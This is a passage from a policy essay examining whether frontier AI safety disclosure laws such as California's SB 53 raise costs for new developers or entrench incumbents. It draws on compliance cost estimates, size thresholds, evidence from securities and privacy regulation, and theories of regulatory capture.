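or about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs a tenth of that, about $14 million. The $5 million is about 4% of the larger run and 36% of the smaller one. The $14 million may be a little low: the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gave an estimate of tens of millions of euros for a run of this size.

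A $5 million compliance cost could well deter an entrant whose largest model used 10^25 FLOP, because it equals 36% of the cost of the training run. However, only the European rules cover such a developer. The full duties of the state laws begin at a size where the same $5 million is 4% of the cost of the training run and 1% of revenue.

A new developer also has to pay for more than renting chips for the final training run. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on whether countries can build their own frontier AI, reports estimates that a single 2026 frontier-class training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also cites the research institute Epoch AI's finding that the hardware and energy cost of the final run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Nothing suggests that the cost of writing safety reports is growing that fast, so it should be a shrinking share of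 total costs for developers at the frontier.

### Published estimates

The $5 million figure is probably too high for disclosure alone. The most relevant published estimate is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules for general-purpose models. It estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months to evaluate the model, at San Francisco salaries. Each tenfold increase in computation would lengthen their work by a third. It added the cost of outside evaluations and a flat €360,000 for technical documentation and quality management.

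| Training computation | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost (sum of the items) | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Computation rises a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the compliance cost rises by only about 70%. This supports the critics' first premise, although it partly reflects The Future Society's assumptions. The percentages are small because the investment includes chip purchases and a year of salaries. The same compliance cost would be around 8% of the $14 million rental cost of a 10^25 run.

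The estimate excludes the cost of delaying a release and of fixing any problems the tests reveal. It also counts only the five extra staff, on the assumption that the developer already employs people who attack its models to find weaknesses. That assumption was fair for OpenAI or Google, but a newcomer might have to hire its whole safety team. The law would then cost the newcomer more than it costs an incumbent in absolute terms as well as proportionally.

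Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated that complying with New York's RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, obtained these figures by asking several AI models to read the bill. The bill was then stricter than the later version, with third-party audits and a ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. At $148 an hour, a rate he has cited for cybersecurity consultants, 2,810 hours would cost about $416,000.

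In the Federal Register (2024), the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP, or that had very large computing clusters, to report to it every quarter and answer its questions about security and test results. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

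Rinehart calculated in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) that the department's total averages 333 hours per company across 15 companies. With five companies, the average would be 1,000 hours. He reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department its total was much too low. Rinehart agreed after asking three AI models, but their answers for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, so one was below the official figure. He calls all such estimates "heroic". Government estimates also have a poor record. A 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

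Most of the larger cost estimates for the EU concern rules for products in sensitive areas, which apply whatever the size of the model. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system, and of up to 17% of a system's total cost. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's statistics office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a *high-risk* system, the act's category for uses such as screening job applicants. The Code of Practice for the most capable models gives no figure, stating only that assessing and mitigating systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources".

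Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what developers pay to comply with SB 53. A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature considered costs to the state, including the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower complaints.

The worked example assumes that compliance costs $5 million. At $1.5 million, which is close to The Future Society's highest figure, compliance would cost the equivalent of 0.3% of $500 million in revenue, 1% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, or 11% of the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run. These figures exclude independent audits, which Illinois will require from 2028.

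### What SB 53 added in its first year

Without a cost estimate, the best measure of SB 53's compliance burden is how much work it added to what developers were already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* concludes that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow. Anthropic said the same about its own practices when it endorsed the bill. A complete system card satisfies SB 53's transparency report requirement and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's law too, so the report mostly repeats a document that large developers would have written anyway.

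SB 53's framework requirement led to more new writing, at least at Anthropic. The company already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary document on how it manages severe risks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports on his Substack, thezvi, that it wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. Mowshowitz, a commentator who favours stronger rules, takes this as proof that a company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real".

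Anthropic may have had a legal reason for keeping the documents separate. SB 53 makes the commitments in a framework enforceable, so it is safer to promise less there than in a voluntary policy. If so, part of the extra work arose because Anthropic had promised more than the law requires. An entrant with no earlier policy would need only one document and could study the incumbents' published frameworks before writing it.

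Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone could define a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. That is a serious weakness in a disclosure law, but it weakens the entrenchment argument, because a small developer could comply with the same minimal report.

Some duties under SB 53 had no counterpart in earlier voluntary practice, including the requirement that large developers regularly send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a cautiously favourable article from a free-market think tank, warns that companies must file these summaries even when nothing has changed, and that they could become a formality. The filings would be a nuisance for a company with $500 million in revenue, but they would hardly be a reason to leave the market.

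This evidence is thin. No developer seems to have published what it spent on SB 53, and one company's second framework is weak evidence about other companies. By October 2026 the law had been in force for only nine months, too short a time to show whether it led anyone to drop a plan to train a frontier model.

### Do exempt developers pay nothing?

Even if all of this is true, defenders of the state laws can reply that the developers critics worry about are exempt. The laws do not cover most AI start-ups. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under RAISE, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

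A start-up that trains its own model above 10^26 FLOP must still produce the basic transparency report, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. If a lawyer spent forty hours on the report at $100 an hour, the work would cost $4,000, or 0.003% of the cost of a $139 million training run.

The cost of the whistleblower rules, which also bind small frontier developers, is harder to estimate. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter article from before the bill passed, calls them a potential "layoff shield". An employee facing dismissal could claim retaliation and get a court order on fairly weak evidence, and the order would stay in force while the company appealed. Such a dispute would hurt a company with thirty employees more than one with five thousand. This cost is still hypothetical, though, and only employees who work on safety incidents could bring such a claim.

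Exempt developers pay very little to comply, while their larger competitors pay much more. The direct effect of the state laws is therefore to give small frontier developers a slight advantage, which is the reverse of raising rivals' costs. The case that the laws entrench incumbents has to rely on indirect effects, and critics have proposed several.

A developer's duties increase sharply when its revenue passes $500 million. *More on SB 53* argues that such jumps distort how firms grow and can reduce the number of challengers that become large enough to compete with incumbents. Brookings mentions a similar worry, that companies might keep their training runs just below 10^26 FLOP or arrange their business to stay under the revenue threshold.

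The size of this effect depends on how much profit a developer would give up by staying below the $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose that crossing it costs $5 million a year and that the developer keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. The developer recovers the cost with $25 million of extra revenue, so it would gain from staying below the threshold only if it expected its revenue to otherwise end up between $500 million and $525 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year passes through that range in less than four weeks. With a compliance cost of $1.5 million, the range shrinks to $7.5 million. The threshold might influence a developer that has stopped growing, but such a company poses little competitive threat to OpenAI.

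The computation threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, while training at that scale becomes more common as computation gets cheaper. In April 2025, about two publicly available models were above 10^26 FLOP and about 30 were above 10^25. (Brookings wrote after SB 53 became law that no model had yet reached 10^26, which seems to be a mistake.) *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, and 103 to 306 above 10^25, with a median of 165. These figures are based on a projection that the computation available for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and they assume that developers will continue to divide it among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

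Those are counts of models, not companies, and they include models that developers may never offer in California or Europe, but the trend still matters for the worked example. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the efficiency of AI chips improves by a factor of 1.65 each year. If rental prices stayed at $2 an hour, the cost of a 10^26 run would fall from $139 million to about $31 million in three years. A compliance cost of $5 million would then equal 16% of the cost of the run, up from 4%. The relative burden of compliance therefore grows for runs at a fixed threshold, even though it shrinks at the frontier as training runs get bigger.

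The revenue condition in the American state laws prevents most of the harm. The problem is more serious in Europe, which has no such condition. The Commission can update its compute threshold, but the Reason Foundation is not sure that California's legislature will act on the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations. Lawmakers could avoid these updates by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning found that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year.

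Technical progress can also move developers out of the laws' reach. The Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss new models that match older ones but needed less computation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests that if progress comes less from larger initial training runs and more from methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers, many more companies may reach the frontier, and laws that use large training runs to identify frontier developers may miss them. Both developments are good reasons to doubt that the thresholds will keep capturing the most dangerous models. But neither supports the claim that the thresholds protect incumbents, because the new entrants would be exempt while incumbents still had to comply.

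Legislators could narrow the exemption once companies depend on it. *More on SB 53* advises developers to plan as though it "will narrow or vanish", citing the legislature's finding that smaller companies' models may later require more legislation. The Reason Foundation adds that if the required reports become routine paperwork, legislators may turn to stricter regulation.

So far, requirements have mostly become lighter for small developers before becoming law. SB 1047, the broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computation cost for a first violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 53 dropped the audits and capped the penalty. New York exempted many start-ups by switching from a spending test to a revenue test, and it delayed enforcement until 2027, as Morrison Foerster notes.

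Illinois later brought back the annual audit, but only for large developers. The best evidence for the critics is the proposed FRONTIER Act, whose revenue threshold is much lower than $500 million and could bring well-funded start-ups under the framework and audit duties. The bill would cover only developers that have also spent $1 billion on AI development, and a start-up with that much spending is unlikely to fail because of a few million dollars in compliance costs. Still, the bill shows that the $500 million threshold could change.

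The exemption for small developers is vulnerable partly because it is based on revenue, while the laws are meant to address risk. *More on SB 53* observes that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP isn't safer because a lean start-up trained it. If a small developer's model contributed to a disaster, legislators would have trouble explaining why they had required the developer to publish only a one-page report.

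This criticism is sound as far as safety goes, but the revenue test has a different purpose. The laws use the computation threshold as a rough measure of risk, and revenue as a measure of a developer's ability to pay for compliance. A legislature that wants to spare entrants has to use something like the revenue test. The drawback of the exemption is that information about some powerful models will be missing. A critic who objects both that the law burdens entrants and that it exempts them is asking for incompatible changes.

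The revenue test does have one flaw that affects entry, which is that it counts all of a company's revenue. A bank or retailer that trained its first frontier model would therefore have the full duties at once. *More on SB 53* cites a count of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million and argues that SB 53 slightly discourages them from building their own models, but concedes that nearly all of them would license a model anyway because training one is so expensive and difficult.

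Even if the law exempts a start-up from safety disclosure, its customers and investors may still expect it. A hospital buying AI services, for example, might ask every bidder for a safety framework simply because OpenAI and Anthropic have one. Brookings expects transparency reports and risk assessments to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, so start-ups may find it worthwhile to adopt them voluntarily. Some venture capital investors said they were concerned that such indirect expectations would raise costs for the companies they fund.

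This is the hardest indirect effect to dismiss, because no statutory exemption can prevent it. It is also the hardest to measure, and Brookings offers no figures. Some corporate customers would demand safety documents even without a law, and a start-up that supplies them may win a contract, which it would not do by filing a form with a state office. Other investors, according to Brookings, see mature governance as a sign that a company is ready to last. A framework would make them more willing to fund a small developer.

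## Evidence from disclosure and compliance rules in other industries

SB 53 is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on competition, but economists have studied older compliance rules using data on thousands of companies. The closest comparison is American securities law, which, like the state AI laws, requires companies to publish information about themselves, with lighter requirements for small ones.

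### Internal controls and the $75 million threshold

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at several large companies. Its most disputed provision, Section 404, concerns *internal controls*, the procedures that a company uses to prevent theft and errors in its accounts. Managers must assess these controls and publish the result, and an outside auditor must give an opinion on them. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), who reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years*, point out that a company may keep a system that its auditors consider significantly flawed, as long as it discloses the flaws. Section 404 therefore works much like a safety disclosure law with an annual audit added, which is roughly what Illinois will have from 2028.

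Starting in 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, repeatedly postponed Section 404 for companies with a *public float* (the market value of shares held by outsiders) below $75 million. Congress made the exemption from the audit permanent in 2010.

The threshold created something close to an experiment, because a company with a float of $76 million had to comply while a probably similar one with $74 million did not. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used this difference to isolate the effect of the rule, and found that it led companies to report their earnings more conservatively, imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms. An earlier draft reported that audit fees doubled for small companies in their first year of compliance, according to *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions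 from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008).

Ettredge, Sherwood and Sun found similar increases in audit fees, averaging 107.8% for the smaller covered companies and 86.4% for the large ones, as Accounting Today reports in *Audit fee increases don't lead to better audit quality, says study*. Costs differed more as a share of revenue. Gao and colleagues cite an industry association's estimate that Section 404 cost the average multibillion-dollar company about 0.5% of revenue and some small companies nearly 3%.

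Companies exempt from Sarbanes-Oxley also paid more for audits. Diepenbrock (2018), in *Sarbanes-Oxley increased audit costs even for firms not under the regulation*, quotes Ettredge as saying that their fees "went up substantially". The researchers attribute this to audit firms raising their prices when demand jumped. The same could happen in AI if Illinois' audit requirement creates a rush for the few people able to audit a frontier developer. An exempt start-up that wanted an audit to reassure a customer would then pay more for it.

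Supporters of Section 404 expected its costs to fall once companies had set up their systems. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that they did, partly because regulators relaxed the audit standard in 2007. In a large SEC survey, most respondents said the changes had cut their costs by at least 25% a year. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues disagree in a 2019 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They compared companies with floats between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015, and estimated that those covered by the audit requirement paid 50% more in audit fees and spent 25% more on overheads. The gap narrowed in 2009 and 2010, then returned to about its earlier size after regulators began to scrutinise the audits more closely. McCallen and colleagues found no sign that the audits made companies' accounts more reliable.

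Both findings could be true, because the survey concerned each company's own costs over time, while McCallen and colleagues measured the gap between covered and exempt companies. If fees fell for both groups, the gap could stay the same. The 25% figure for overheads needs more caution than the one for audit fees, since overheads include many costs unrelated to internal controls.

Investors also seem to have expected the 2002 reforms to be harder on small firms. Chhaochharia and Grinstein studied share prices around the announcements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules. Among the companies that had the most changes to make, large companies' shares rose relative to the market, while small companies' shares fell.

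These studies are good evidence that a disclosure rule with an audit can cost small companies proportionally more, and that the cost can last. They are weaker evidence of entrenchment because they did not measure market shares, and a higher audit fee or a lower share price does not show that a larger competitor took the small company's customers.

### Bunching below a threshold

An exemption creates a different problem because companies may stay small to keep it. Suppose that without any rule there would be 100 companies at each size from 45 to 60 employees. With a costly duty that begins at 50 employees, researchers count 250 companies with 49 employees and only 75 at each size from 50 to 55. The 150 extra companies at 49 employees match the 150 missing from sizes 50 to 55, and this crowding just below a limit is called *bunching*.

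Bunching also indicates how much a duty costs. As with the $500 million revenue threshold, a company gains by staying below the limit only if the duty would cost more than the profit it gives up. The further the gap extends above the limit, the more expensive the duty must be.

Many French labour laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, such as the duty to set up a works council. Garicano, Lelarge and van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to fit an economic model of firm size with and without these laws. They estimated that the laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.

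An earlier version of the study also estimated that the laws mainly benefited small firms. Workers lost the most, and large firms lost less. In the model, the laws lead large firms to hire fewer people, which lowers wages and so reduces exempt firms' labour costs. The estimated total loss depended heavily on whether wages could fall. It was below 1% of GDP if they could and above 5% if they could not.

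The French result is some evidence against the view that size thresholds protect the biggest companies, since they were among the losers. It also concerns a cost that grows with every employee, whereas the cost of a frontier AI framework is mostly fixed.

Gao and colleagues (2009) looked for the same behaviour around the $75 million float threshold. The 2008 draft of their study covers companies worth up to $150 million, with 6,946 yearly observations. They compared exempt companies with covered ones between June 2003 and December 2005. They then made the same comparison for 1999 to 2001, before the law existed, sorting companies by the later rules. They attributed any change in the difference between the groups to the law.

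| What exempt companies did | Estimated effect of the law | Rate in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|
| Had a float below $75 million a year later | 8.5 percentage points more likely | 77% |
| Bought another company | 2.2 points less likely | 9.8% |
| Paid cash to shareholders | 1.9 points more likely, plus 3.2 points for those with a float of $45 million or more | 9.8% |
| Reported higher earnings in the quarter that decided their status | 5.4 points less likely | 50.6% |

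Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million, which were closest to losing the exemption, also cut their investment by 3.3% of total assets relative to smaller exempt companies. Some tactics were only cosmetic. Exempt companies published a larger share of bad news in their second quarter, which would have lowered their share price when the SEC measured float on the last business day of that quarter. Nondorf, Singer and You likewise found in *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value.

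Several of these estimates, including those for acquisitions and earnings, are only marginally significant, and the result on bad news is based on 175 company quarters. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders' money or avoiding scrutiny of themselves. They also made no claim about whether exempting small firms is a good idea overall.

Until December 2005, companies had an unusually strong reason to avoid crossing this threshold, because a company that crossed it stayed covered until its revenue and float had both been below $25 million for two years in a row. California's test uses only the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earns $520 million one year and $480 million the next loses its large-developer duties.

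Bunching at $75 million did not last. Dharmapala (2023) examined the distribution of floats directly. An earlier draft, *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* (2016), describes the data as about 161,000 yearly observations from 1993 to 2015. Dharmapala found a modest amount of bunching after the act, mostly between 2003 and 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. This is odd if the extra costs estimated by McCallen and colleagues persisted. Compliance may have cost less than they thought, or holding down a share price may be so expensive that companies put up with a costly rule. He warns that bunching alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody observes what it costs to stay below the threshold.

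Bunching also complicates studies such as Iliev's. If the companies that the audit would hurt most deliberately stay at $74 million, those at $76 million are no longer a fair comparison.

### Lighter rules for companies going public

The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of 2012 reduced disclosure requirements for most companies selling shares to the public for the first time, but not for the largest. Qualifying companies could also put off the audit of their internal controls for up to five years.

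Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO volume*, estimated that the act led to 21 additional listings a year, a rise of 25%, after controlling for market conditions. The response was strongest among biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, whose disclosures can be especially useful to competitors. If the estimate is right, disclosure rules had been keeping some companies out of the stock market, both because of the paperwork and because companies wanted to protect their secrets. AI developers have similar secrets, although the state laws let them redact trade secrets from what they publish.

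Later work was less favourable to the JOBS Act. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) examined 312 companies that filed to go public under the act between April 2012 and April 2015 and found no reduction in accounting, legal or underwriting fees. The companies also sold their shares at a larger discount to the price at which the shares then traded, a hidden cost of raising money. This extra discount appeared only among larger companies that had newly gained the right to disclose less, plausibly because investors offer less for a company they know less about. Chaplinsky concluded in Darden's *The JOBS Act* that many of the intended benefits, including more listings, had not conclusively appeared.

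The findings differ partly because they concern different outcomes, since an act can lead more companies to list without making each listing cheaper. The estimate of 21 listings also covers only the two years after the act, when the stock market was strong, and depends on how well the controls removed the market's effect. Listings later declined even though share prices kept rising.

The effect was clearer when regulators let small listed companies sell new shares faster. Gustafson and Iliev (2015), in *The Real Effects of Equity Issuance Frictions*, found that these companies issued 40% more equity a year and increased their investment by 19%. The reform removed a delay in raising money, so it is more relevant to licensing, which could delay a model's release, than to the duty to publish a report.

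### Rules with few size exemptions

Regulation Fair Disclosure, an SEC rule adopted in 2000, stops listed companies of any size from giving important information to favoured analysts before everyone else. Complying takes little paperwork. But according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Enhanced Stock Disclosure Rules Have Raised Costs for Small Firms*, analysts shifted their attention away from small companies, whose cost of capital then rose. The article repeats an estimate that lost coverage cost such companies about 1.4 percentage points a year. Evidently, a disclosure rule can disadvantage small firms by changing how outsiders behave, even when compliance is cheap.

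Opponents of AI rules often point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It restricts what organisations may do with personal data and gives people rights over data about themselves. Small companies have to follow nearly all of it. The GDPR appeals to critics as a precedent because it is recent, concerns software and seems to have helped some of the companies that many people hoped it would restrain. Pethokoukis (2022), of the American Enterprise Institute, called its unintended consequences "a caution flag for American policymakers" who wanted similar internet regulation.

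Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg measured one of those consequences in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). Most websites use outside technology vendors, for instance to place advertisements or count visitors. The study tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites before and after the GDPR. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the top vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly among vendors that handle personal data. Google and Facebook gained ground, as the trade publication AdExchanger reported in *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds*.

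Concentration can rise even if the leading firm gains no customers. Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. For three vendors with 50, 30 and 20 customers, the score is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If the smallest vendor loses all its customers and none of them switch to the other two, the remaining shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, and the score rises to about 0.53, although the leader still has 50 customers. Because the market shrank by 15%, part of the increase in concentration may have happened this way, which would still leave small vendors in a weaker position than before.

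The overall rise in concentration had faded by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising vendors. The persistent rise in advertising, a category worth billions of dollars, might count as entrenchment in the sense critics of AI laws intend, but the overall rise does not because it disappeared within months.

Johnson and colleagues gave two reasons to expect concentration in a 2020 presentation. Large vendors have more resources for compliance, and websites may prefer them because their products are better. Websites also have a further reason to choose a well-known vendor, because sharing visitors' data with a careless one can get them into legal trouble.

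Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported much larger effects. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to disappear. In the following quarters, the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the regulation reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the paper, adds in its summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, that apps became less intrusive, which was the purpose of the law.

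Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study lacked a control condition and a key variable, so it probably overestimated the exits. Without a group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, it is hard to know how many would have disappeared anyway. If Google had removed abandoned apps in the same months, for example, a before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute those removals to the GDPR. The criticism applies less to the fall in new apps, but that figure has no control group either. It is believable that the GDPR increased exits and reduced the number of new apps, but the size of these effects is much less certain.

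### How far the comparison reaches

Small firms usually lost ground to large ones, at least for a while, when a rule applied to nearly everyone. Firms exempted for being small kept a cost advantage, and the harm fell mainly on those near the threshold, which held back their growth to stay below it. None of the studies found that large firms benefited because smaller ones were exempt. SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois belong with the rules that exempt small firms. The EU's AI Act is closer to the rules that applied to nearly everyone because it has no revenue condition, although its heavier duties cover only developers of very large models.

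The GDPR also differs from the state AI laws because it limits the use of personal data. Many apps and advertising vendors earn their income from that data, so complying could mean giving up part of their business. A developer that publishes a framework under SB 53 can train and sell the same model as before. Much of the damage that Janßen and colleagues attribute to the GDPR therefore could not happen under a pure disclosure requirement, even one that applied to every start-up in California.

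The comparison is also weaker because frontier developers need far more capital. The covered companies in Gao and colleagues' sample had median sales of $79.5 million after the act. A large frontier developer earns at least six times as much and has already paid for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. An extra million dollars in audit fees can lead a small manufacturer to leave the stock exchange, but a similar expense is unlikely to stop a company from building a frontier model.

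Bunching just below a limit suits companies that expect to stay near it. A firm with a float of $70 million might remain there for years, and a French workshop might have 49 employees for decades. But an AI developer whose revenue doubles every year has little to gain from stopping just below $500 million. Bunching in training computation seems more plausible, since a developer chooses the size of a run in advance and could stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP with little loss of quality.

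The mechanism behind the vendor study applies better to AI. Business customers choose AI models somewhat as websites choose vendors, so the GDPR evidence lends credibility to the indirect effect that Brookings expected in procurement. But websites faced legal risk themselves, whereas SB 53 does not penalise a hospital for buying from an exempt start-up.

The exemption from Section 404 grew after the law passed, rather than narrowing as some fear exemptions will. Postponements became a permanent exemption, and Congress then added relief for newly listed companies. A 2026 proposal would raise the threshold for the internal-control audit to a float of $2 billion, according to the software vendor Ideagen's *The float you can't check*. Small listed companies are numerous and had organised support in Washington, which small frontier developers may not have.

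The hardest difference to deal with is the number of companies. Gao and colleagues had 1,291 companies in the years after the act, whereas the Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that at most 15 exceeded its similar thresholds for AI. With so few, no statistical test could distinguish bunching from coincidence. An average effect estimated from thousands of firms is also a poor guide to such a small market. If a disclosure law discouraged a single well-funded entrant, it could reduce competition considerably, and a study of this kind would not detect it.

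## Regulatory capture and the lobbying record

The studies of older rules measured what happened to firms once a rule was in force. Regulatory capture also concerns how the rule came about, so cost data alone cannot prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses a stricter definition, under which the industry must direct regulation towards its own interests consistently or repeatedly, and through its own "intent and action".

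### Buying a rule or winning over an agency

The best-known theory of regulatory capture is George Stigler's. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist argued that industries generally acquire regulation, and that the state designs and operates it mainly for their benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) On this account, an industry wants the state's power to compel people, and can use it to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Subsidies are often the least attractive of these, because they draw in newcomers who take a share. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American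 airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on trucks, whose size and weight every American state limited in the early 1930s. Trucks took business from railways mainly on short journeys, so if railways influenced the limits, states with short rail journeys should have had the strictest ones. The limits on four-wheel trucks in 48 states followed that pattern. They were also looser where more farmers owned trucks and where roads were better, and the three factors together explained about half of the variation. States with short rail journeys may have differed in other ways, such as how crowded their roads were. But the railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, while a truck serving two or more, which competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

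Critics of SB 53 make a similar argument when they say that large developers want disclosure laws. They seldom mention Stigler's qualification that politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%. An exemption for developers with less than $500 million in revenue looks more like those quotas than like the truck limits.

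In an older account of capture, a legislature creates an agency to restrain an industry, and the industry later wins the agency over. The political scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein developed this account in the 1950s from the history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways. One of their main pieces of evidence was an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the act that created the commission. Olney wrote that the commission's supervision was almost entirely nominal and that it would increasingly take the railways' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss reply that the letter shows only that one observer, who may have had a stake in the matter, predicted capture.

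Applied to AI, Stigler's account is a reason to examine how legislators wrote SB 53, and the older account is a reason to examine how officials will apply it. California's officials have little to decide, because developers choose the contents of their own frameworks. New York's new office can write further reporting rules, and under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department would set minimum standards for frameworks, so the industry would have more to gain from winning over officials at either agency. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects a central regulator partly for reasons of political economy. He would let developers opt in to oversight by competing private bodies in exchange for protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models.

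An industry can also use its influence to weaken or remove rules. Carpenter and Moss call this *corrosive capture*, and observe that much, if not most, discussion of capture in recent decades has been about it. A developer that persuaded a legislature to drop safety reporting against the public interest would be engaging in capture just as much as one that obtained a reporting rule to hurt its rivals.

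### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
- show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

A motive isn't enough to meet this standard. They compare it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the killing. The police should investigate the son, but a court shouldn't convict him on the argument alone.

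Showing that a law benefits an industry isn't enough to prove capture either. Stigler thought one should infer a law's intended effects from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. By Stigler's method, one could conclude that small frontier developers got SB 53 passed for their own benefit, because it costs them almost nothing and costs their larger competitors more.

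A lack of complaints from large companies can also be misleading. After large textile firms had met the federal limits on cotton dust, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American regulations would explain the silence equally well. OpenAI and Google may likewise stop complaining about SB 53 once they have written their frameworks, but that would be weak evidence that they value the law as a barrier to competitors.

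Carpenter and Moss's standard is hard to meet because lobbying mostly happens in private, and they accept that it may miss real cases. The Regulatory Review contrasts their definition with the view of Sidney Shapiro, a law professor, who regards an agency's habit of adopting rules that favour the companies it regulates as a reason to suspect capture. His approach suits agencies with a long record of decisions but is of little use for judging a single new statute.

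*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman of safety rules that favoured large firms. Established drug companies cope much better than small innovators with the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to exit. Both may be cases of entrenchment, but they don't show that large firms wrote the rules.

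People who allege capture also have interests. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* covers 41 Food and Drug Administration regulations and guidance documents. Interest groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when given the same definition of capture, and groups that did not get what they wanted were more likely to say that it had. An investor who lost the argument over SB 53 might therefore believe that the law resulted from capture and still be wrong.

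### Bootleggers and Baptists

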